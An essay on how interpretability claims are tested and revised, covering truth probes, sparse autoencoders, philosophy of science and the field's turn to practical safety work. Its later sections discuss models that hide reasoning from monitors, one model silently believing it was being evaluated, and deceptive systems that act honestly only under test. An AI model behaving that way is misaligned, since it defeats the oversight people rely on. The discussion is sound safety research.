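These experiments concern which function a network computes, but interpretability researchers usually want to know how the network computes it. The two ways of computing "exclusive or" give the same answers for every input, so a bias towards simple functions can't favour one over the other. To justify preferring simpler mechanisms, we need evidence that training tends to produce them.

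The permutation networks provide some evidence that training seems to favour economy. They tended to learn representations that need fewer neurons for a full circuit, even when the matrices were the same size. But researchers identified this measure of economy only after they understood the mechanism better, and it may not apply to very wide networks, where neurons are plentiful. Compensation after ablation is another reason for caution, because it suggests that training can leave a network with more machinery than a minimal explanation would include.

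It would be safer to measure the bias directly. Suppose researchers train 50 networks on the same task and find that 40 use one mechanism and 10 use another. If the evidence from a 51st network fits both equally well, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the more common mechanism, regardless of which looks simpler. This works only if researchers can train many networks on the task and reliably tell the mechanisms apart in at least some of them. Companies don't train a large commercial model 50 times, so anyone who appeals to such a bias in a large model has to assume that it carries over from much smaller networks.

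## How interpretability claims have been corrected, withdrawn or abandoned

Researchers sometimes accept an explanation because it is simple or covers many cases, and later find that it is wrong. A journal or conference can then retract the paper, which tells readers not to rely on it, or the original authors can publish a correction. If other researchers refute the claim, the paper usually stays in print unchanged. People can also stop using a method, sometimes without anyone having shown that a particular statement about it was false.

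The disputes over BERT's neurons, truth probes and sparse autoencoders are among the best known in the field, and none led to a formal retraction. Corrections by authors are easier to find. Arthur Conmy, for instance, worked on both the paper that first labelled head 10.7 of GPT-2 small and the one that replaced the label. In a more direct correction, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) revised early results its authors had posted a few months before on whether sparse autoencoders make better probes, and described the results as "now substantially more negative". Much interpretability research first appears in blog posts, so a correction is often just another post, and someone who finds only the first may never see it.

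### Duhem's problem

A failed prediction doesn't by itself tell researchers what to correct. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone, because the derivation also needs assumptions about the instruments, the sample and the background theory. With H for the hypothesis, A₁ and A₂ for two such assumptions and O for the predicted observation, a failed test has this form:

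1. If H, A₁ and A₂ are all true, O will happen.
2. O did not happen.
3. So at least one of H, A₁ and A₂ is false.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and correctly inferred that there was an unseen planet. Later in the nineteenth century, Leverrier used the same reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found the planet he proposed. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for the orbit with general relativity.

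How much blame each assumption deserves depends on how well supported it was beforehand. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure of a hypothesis and, independently, 60 per cent sure that the measuring method works, and the prediction fails whenever either is false. Both are true with probability 0.54, so the test fails with probability 0.46. After a failure,

P(hypothesis is true) = (0.9 × 0.4) / 0.46 = 0.78

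P(method works) = (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.46 = 0.13

The researcher keeps the hypothesis mainly because they trusted it more than the method to begin with. A colleague who trusted the method more would draw the opposite conclusion from the same failure. They would have to test the method on something else to settle the disagreement.

### A neuron in BERT with several meanings

Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested one concept in one collection and different concepts in two others. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have had seemingly good evidence for a label and no sign that anything was wrong.

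If the neuron represented the concept on its label, the top sentences from a new collection should have shown that concept too. They didn't, which could mean that the neuron has no single meaning, but the choice of collections or mistakes by the people reading the sentences could also explain the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues think three things contribute to the illusion.

One reason is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. If a neuron responds equally to song titles and to the dates of battles, a collection of questions about pop music would show only its response to song titles, and a history book only its response to the dates. Another reason is that BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction. Finally,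 people sometimes imagine a pattern in a set of ten sentences.

The team also examined random directions as a null model and found the same illusion. A set of similar top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special, since an arbitrary direction would often produce one too. Researchers had to give up labelling a neuron from a single dataset, and the paper recommends using several. The result leaves open whether BERT has other directions that keep the same meaning across all datasets.

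### A test for truth that other features also pass

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. Ordinary probes need labelled examples, which people can't provide for questions they can't answer. The team's method, contrast-consistent search, instead relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

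The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe to give each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. With p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text, training minimizes the average of

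[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]²

The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The right-hand term penalizes hedging, because a probe could otherwise output 0.5 every time.

| p₊ | p₋ | Inconsistency | Hedging | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

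Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time. When the team asked the models directly and corrected for any bias towards one answer, the figure was 67.2 per cent. The team left a sixth model out of both averages because its training had included most of the test material. They also tried to mislead the models by placing other questions, with wrong answers, before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, as one would expect if the probe were measuring something other than what the model was about to write.

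Consistency is only an indirect sign of truth, so the argument also needed a premise about other features that could explain it. Burns and colleagues proposed that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this premise doesn't hold for the penalty above. A probe can minimise the penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe answers p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, both terms are zero for every question, so this probe scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

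The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, or even that a linear probe can express them, so the team ran experiments. In one, a model called Chinchilla had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the team added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of them had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive or negative.

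The experiment's controls leave few plausible explanations for the failure other than a mistaken assumption that truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts. Probes trained with labels still worked well on the altered prompts, so the extra words had not erased the information about the review from the activations. Two standard methods that make no use of consistency, one of which just finds the direction along which the activations vary most, failed in the same way. The problem was therefore probably not a sound penalty combined with a poor training procedure.

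The refutation is more secure than Farquhar and colleagues' explanation of what the probes detect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the probes may not track Alice's opinion. Her opinion and the label at the end of the text are each given as "positive" or "negative", so a probe could get the same results by checking whether the two words match. Under either explanation, the probes don't find what the model knows about the review.

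The original accuracy figures remain valid, as does the evidence that models contain information about the right answers. But the argument that consistency identifies this information as the model's knowledge has failed. Even the accuracy seems to come mainly from the method's use of pairs of texts, with consistency adding little. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation from the original paper's data that the simpler method of finding the direction of greatest variation is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective.

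Researchers have since built other methods that don't use labels, and they now treat prominence as a condition for success. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another. To test its limits, the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than guessing.

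That task was meant to be impossible, but the problem also arises on reasonable tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search, on pairs of solutions to maths problems. They added extra punctuation to one solution in each pair or had a character agree with it. The methods did worse when the added feature was more prominent. Most methods also sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only partly.

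### Predictions published before a paper

Sparse autoencoders raised larger hopes than truth probes did. In 2023 Anthropic reported that the autoencoders could split the activations of a one-layer model into features that mostly had a single meaning. In May 2024 it reported similar features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in its answers. Some people in AI safety hoped that researchers could eventually list everything a model represents and check the list for signs of danger.

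Sixteen days before the 2024 paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on the subject would do, with a probability for each. When it came out, he judged that it had done three of the ten, the only three to which he had given more than 50 per cent. It had not, for example, found and removed a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could.

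He also scored the paper. For a prediction with probability p, it gained 1 − p if it did the thing and lost p if it didn't. The total is therefore the number of predictions that came true minus the number he expected, which is the sum of his probabilities:

score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. The shortfall was less than one prediction in ten, which could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence by itself. Writing down predictions in advance is still valuable because it stops a critic from adjusting the standard after seeing the results. But it doesn't solve Duhem's problem. The paper didn't compare its features with other ways of changing a model, which could mean that autoencoders do badly in such comparisons or just that nobody had run one.

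### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a comparison of this kind. They reasoned that sparse autoencoders should already be useful for something if they were going to help with ambitious goals later. The task was to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, including prompts that use a trick to get past the model's safeguards. The team trained probes on some tricks and tested them on others.

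The researchers expected probes restricted to a few autoencoder features to do best on prompts that used new tricks. An ordinary linear probe can use everything in the activations, including accidental patterns in the training prompts, whereas the restricted probes should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

Instead, the linear probe did better. It scored above 0.999 on both familiar and new prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

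*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods of steering a model, which means making it write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning the model came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

### What might be at fault

The prediction about harmful prompts depended on more than the claim that sparse autoencoders find a model's concepts. Its failure could be due to the training objective, the labels, the idea that concepts are directions, or the choice of task.

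Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few directions, and a concept can matter a great deal to a user while contributing little to that accuracy. Smith and colleagues checked for lost information by training linear probes on the reconstructed activations. On the new prompts, these scored about 0.05 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.04 lower after the extra training, so the autoencoders discard some relevant information. But on the training prompts the gap was only about 0.001, far too small to explain why single features failed there. The reconstructions had kept the information, but it was spread over many features.

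The labels seem to account for part of the failure at steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatically written labels with tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others. With the best matches from several forums, steering came close to the fine-tuning method in *AxBench*, although prompting still did better.

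Their rebuttal has a Duhem problem of its own, because they changed several things at once. Besides relabeling the features, they kept only the 50 best matches from each forum and chose the strength of the intervention separately for each feature, where the earlier study had used one setting for all. The selected features still steered better than random features when given their old labels back, so some of the improvement came from choosing good features and not from describing them better. Labels can't explain the results on harmful prompts, because those probes used the features' activity and not their labels.

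Labels often pass tests that are too easy, as the high scores for autoencoders on random networks had already suggested. Suppose a feature responds only to grief at funerals but is labelled "sadness". A test that mixes the feature's top texts with random ones will rarely include any other kind of sadness, so the label will look accurate. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble the feature's top texts but don't activate it. A sad sentence about a lost football match would count against the label "sadness". They found that existing explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook features with more than one meaning. This test is more severe in Mayo's sense, because a label that is too broad will probably fail it.

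**The idea that concepts are directions** has a weak form, that some concepts correspond to directions, and a strong form, that a model's representations consist entirely of such directions. The linear probe's success is evidence for the weak form, since one direction was enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lewis Smith, who led the DeepMind study with Rajamanoharan, had argued against the strong form in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and later wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title. If he is right, no autoencoder could list all of a model's concepts, however well it was trained. But that would not explain why autoencoders failed to isolate a direction that an ordinary probe found easily.

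The method's defenders mainly criticized the choice of task. Sam Marks, whose idea had led to the matrix account of the permutation networks, argued that even an autoencoder that decomposed activations perfectly might have failed this test. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers handle new cases better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false however well autoencoders work. The features might represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones, which Smith and colleagues list among their possible explanations.

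Another participant in the discussion with Marks objected that the task starts from a human concept, while the appeal of autoencoders is that they might find the model's own concepts. If the model has a category that overlaps almost completely with harmful intent but differs in a few cases, an autoencoder that found it would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though it had described the model correctly. The commenter suggested predicting what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse. This would test the explanation better, because a feature that matched the model's own category should then have the advantage.

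### Giving up a method without settling the blame

Smith and colleagues suspected several of these faults contributed but said they couldn't draw a clear conclusion. They still moved most of their effort elsewhere, as part of a wider turn to practical aims. A team can reasonably stop working on a method before it knows why the method's results are disappointing.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained in the exchange with Marks that the decision rested on several kinds of evidence. Autoencoders had failed at several practical tasks, researchers kept finding technical defects in them, and the few successes seemed contrived. This is a sensible response to Duhem's problem, because when tests that make different assumptions all fail, something they share is more likely to be at fault. However, the tests were less varied than they might seem, since both DeepMind's study and *AxBench* used Gemma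 Scope, a single collection of autoencoders for one family of models. Marks also thought that some of the failures should lower confidence in interpretability generally. When asking the model works better than any method that looks inside it, the result is only weak evidence against autoencoders in particular.

The autoencoders did have one success in the DeepMind study. A feature for question marks turned out to be very good at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, and the team realized that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without autoencoders could identify such problems about as well. (Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on that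 paper too, so it isn't an independent check on DeepMind's conclusions.)

Most researchers in these exchanges gave up the claim that autoencoder features are the model's true units. One participant compared autoencoders to clustering methods, which give a useful first impression of data but often put the boundaries in odd places. Marks replied that he had always used autoencoders this way, and accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate list had good reason to change their minds.

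Work on the method has continued on these more modest terms. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* appeared in November 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen defend autoencoders against the harshest results, but they describe steering with them as a controlled way of damaging a model and don't recommend it for products. They value it as an experiment. If amplifying a feature makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is less likely to merely reflect the particular texts used to choose it.

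## Whether the best explanation must be true or only useful

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders only for a first impression of a model treat the feature labels as useful without believing they are strictly true, much as an engineer treats air as a continuous fluid while knowing it consists of molecules. In Harman's account, inference to the best explanation ends in believing that a hypothesis is true, so these researchers must be accepting explanations in some weaker sense. Philosophers of science disagree about how much a scientist should believe when accepting a theory, and their main positions also apply to explanations of neural networks.

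### What acceptance commits a researcher to

One proposal is that GPT-2 small completes text ending in "John gave a drink to" by finding the names, removing any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. A realist who accepts this proposal believes that the network carries out those steps whether or not anyone ever looks inside it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism about networks. They argue that a network does well on new inputs by picking up regularities in its training data, and that the structure it forms along the way amounts to an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal version of this the ur-explanation. In their sense, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at every stage:

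sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i, on inputs from D

Here sᵢ is the activation that the explanation predicts, xᵢ is the actual one, and D is the range of inputs. The things an explanation mentions must exist, even if it predicts the right outputs. In one of their examples, someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This describes a chain of causes, but it fails as an explanation because the aether does not exist.

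For a realist, an explanation can be useful and still be wrong. The teams that disagreed about permutation networks all assumed that the networks multiplied in some definite way, so they had a reason to keep looking when an account left details unexplained. If they had cared only about convenience, they could have kept whichever account was easier to use. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the ur-explanation is unique, which their argument doesn't establish. A realist can speak of *the* mechanism only if the question is identifiable.

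Van Fraassen proposed an alternative, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his view, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable things is true. A physicist can use the theory of electrons every day and remain agnostic about whether there are any. A true theory is always empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory may be false, so

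P(theory is true) ≤ P(theory is empirically adequate)

No observation could favour the belief that an explanation is true over the weaker belief that it is correct about everything observable, because both imply the same observations. The realist, who holds the stronger belief, therefore runs a greater risk of being wrong without gaining any predictions.

Van Fraassen counted as observable only what people can perceive without instruments, which would exclude activations. For neural networks, it makes more sense to count whatever researchers can record, including activations, outputs and the results of interventions. An empiricist who accepts this definition might believe that patching a certain head will always change "Susan" to "Maria", but take no position on whether the head represents a name.

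Pragmatists ask whether an explanation supports prediction and control for a stated purpose. They can point out that how accurate an explanation should be depends on what it is for. A rough account may be enough to steer a chatbot away from a topic, but not to guarantee that it will never help anyone build a weapon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. A stated purpose also lets people agree about a result when they disagree about what is true. Defenders and critics of sparse autoencoders could all see that an ordinary probe was better at detecting harmful prompts, although they still disagreed about what the features were.

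### The argument from success

Realists usually appeal to success. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this argument twice. They first argue that networks make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be miraculous if their representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

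Van Fraassen thought that the success of scientific theories could be explained without assuming they are true. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the surviving theories are bound to be successful, just as the surviving mice are the ones that run from cats. Training selects networks in a similar way, by adjusting them until their predictions are good. Realists answer that selection explains why the survivors have succeeded so far, but not what makes them succeed in new cases.

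A theory can make successful predictions even if it is wrong about what exists. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as a wave, which he took to be a vibration of the aether. Siméon Poisson showed that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. This seemed absurd, but François Arago then observed the spot. The theory had predicted it correctly, although the aether doesn't exist. Realists reply that the prediction came from the mathematics of waves, which later physics kept. If that is right, a successful prediction supports only the parts of an explanation that helped to produce it.

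A researcher can predict that amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" will make the model write about baseball by assuming only that this direction can push the output towards baseball, without the further claim that the model normally uses the direction to represent baseball. Experiments with dormant pathways and random attention heads have shown that steering can succeed even when this kind of further claim is false.

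In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual neurons in open models by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering with these neurons required no further training and worked about as well as steering with trained methods. If plain neurons and directions from a second network steer a model equally well, successful steering can't show which of them are the model's real units.

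An explanation can pass a test that it would be unlikely to pass by luck and still be improbable, if few of the proposed explanations are true. Most alarms from a feature labelled "deception" could be false for the same reason, if deception is rare. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 proposed mechanisms are real, and a test passes all of the real ones and 10 per cent of the others. About two thirds of the mechanisms that pass are then false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier formal version of the argument from success left out these base rates, and they refer readers to a version that avoids the mistake.

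A successful prediction is most useful when it would be surprising if the explanation were false, as Mayo requires of severe tests. Suppose steering has a 90 per cent chance of working if the explanation is true and 60 per cent if it is false. Success then multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only 1.5. A riskier prediction might have a 60 per cent chance of success if the explanation is true and 3 per cent if it is false, so its success would multiply the odds by 20. The three-step account of GPT-2 small produced a riskier prediction about extra mentions of Mary, because few other accounts of the model would have led anyone to expect the errors those mentions caused.

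Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the 2023 account of how networks do modular addition as an example of a faithful explanation. Later researchers dispute its description of how such networks combine the two numbers in their first layer of neurons. An explanation can therefore make many correct predictions and still be wrong about a step.

### Whether a short enough explanation exists

Even if realists are right that networks contain explanations, people might be unable to understand them. A network may use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but can't be translated into human terms. Their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that there are few or none. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either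 form, although they think interpretability can't succeed unless the weak one is true.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that an explanation short enough to be useful may not exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

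They add that a summary of a model leaves out unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They would start from higher-level patterns, as scientists do with other complex systems. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty.

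One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to replace the thing it explains, so it can be much shorter. "The model retrieves stored facts about the subject, then passes the answer to the end of the sentence" is a short account of factual recall, even if the facts take up gigabytes. This account helps a researcher who wants to know the method, but it doesn't help with unusual cases if the exceptions are among the stored details it leaves out.

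The two sides also have different lengths in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation is short enough if its length grows more slowly than the number of weights, and they allow readers plenty of time and memory aids. If the length grew with the square root of the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need a million symbols, about as much text as two novels. An explanation of that length could exist even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph-length explanation is enough. Someone would still have to show that people could use it to predict what the model does.

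In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts replies to a related doubt by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a good reason to expect informative experiments, but a weaker reason to expect simple mechanisms, because people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, and training produced the mechanisms.

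In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He used to think that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, but now thinks this was mostly a misreading.

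If he is right, one major reason for pessimism disappears. But a list of millions of labelled neurons is still very long, and the labels may fail on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the original hope was to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet seen. The post also describes another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Because loss is an average, the removed activations could still matter in rare cases. If the whole increase came from one input in 1,000, and those inputs had started with an average loss, their loss would now be 30 times as high.

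Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal faces the same difficulty. A pattern of activity that makes a model more honest on the prompts researchers tried may not do so on others, and researchers working at a higher level still need to test whether it does.

### The practical turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. His co-authors included Chughtai, McDougall and Conmy, who had worked on some of the field's best-known mechanisms. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments.

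The essay recommends that researchers choose a meaningful goal for AI safety and then a proxy task, which is a measurable problem for tracking progress toward that goal. It advises them to start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail. One task it suggests is discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

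A realist could welcome that task, because it has a right answer. If investigators can find the hidden goal without being told, their method has probably detected something real. Success on other proxy tasks is weaker evidence that an explanation is true. A method might stop an unwanted behaviour by damaging a part of the model it depends on, even if the researcher's account of what causes the behaviour is wrong.

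*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the new approach, argues that when researchers try both to understand a model and to improve a metric, the metric takes over. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another critic doubted that anyone can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. This is a fair objection to judging every project by its immediate use, but it doesn't show that a particular line of basic research will prove useful. Nanda's approach also leaves room for curiosity-driven work, provided that researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually check the results on a proxy task.

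Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by decomposing it into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents, and investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

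Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that tools for describing its internal activity in words are improving. Anthropic already relies on these tools for some of its monitoring, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second uses only that description to produce an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h:

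h → description → ĥ

This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. Suppose the description reads "a nurse in Toronto asks about doses", and the second copy relies only on "nurse" and "doses". "Toronto" could then be false without reducing the reward. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related complaint that the first copy may invent the thoughts people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words.

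But the descriptions did become more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. They also helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. A pragmatist could therefore use the tool as a source of leads without believing every sentence it produces. A realist could believe a particular description once other methods had confirmed it.

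### Conditions nobody has tested

Whether researchers are realists, empiricists or pragmatists makes little practical difference where they can check the results. All three can use the same explanation to flag the same harmful prompts, and all will notice if it stops working. They disagree about whether the explanation must also hold in untested conditions, and about what would justify relying on it there.

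A pragmatist needs an explanation to hold only where its purpose requires. For a filter that people check every day, a good track record may be enough. But if the purpose is to judge whether a model is deceptive, the explanation has to hold when the model is unsupervised or believes nobody is testing it. A track record from tests is little help, since "the model is honest" and "the model is honest when it expects a test" both predict good behaviour during tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call deceptive systems anti-inductive, because their past behaviour may be designed to mislead anyone who generalizes from it.

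*Returning to the Neuron Basis* discusses attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers check whether these attempts worked by testing that the models answer fewer questions about the topic correctly. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding and removal would both explain the low scores, but only hidden knowledge could be recovered if someone found a way to unlock it.

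More testing helps only up to a point, even with an honest model. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to avoid this limit by estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour from the algorithm a model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would record structure as it forms during training, use it to calculate how often the model would fail on a given range of inputs, and then train the model to lower that estimate. They would not need to see a failure first. The estimate would have to be accurate for inputs that nobody has run, but people might not have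 to understand the structure behind it, which would weaken the objection about short explanations. The plan still depends on solving several technical problems.

An explanation is empirically adequate only if it fits everything observable that will ever happen, including every future conversation with the model. An empiricist who believes that an explanation is empirically adequate therefore goes far beyond the tests, and refusing to believe in the mechanism doesn't make that belief any safer. The realist has a reason to extrapolate, since a real mechanism that produced the behaviour in the tests may also operate elsewhere.

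Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a faithful explanation relative to a range of inputs. An explanation could therefore be true of how a model answers ordinary questions but omit a mechanism that becomes active only when the model detects a chance to deceive someone. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers would need to know that their explanation is true and that it leaves out nothing important.

This makes it easier to establish that a model is deceptive than that it isn't. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as hopeful that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". One confirmed case of a model planning to mislead its users shows that it can do so, even if researchers don't understand the rest of the network. If a search finds no such plan, there may be none, or it may lie in a part of the model or arise in a situation that nobody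 has examined.
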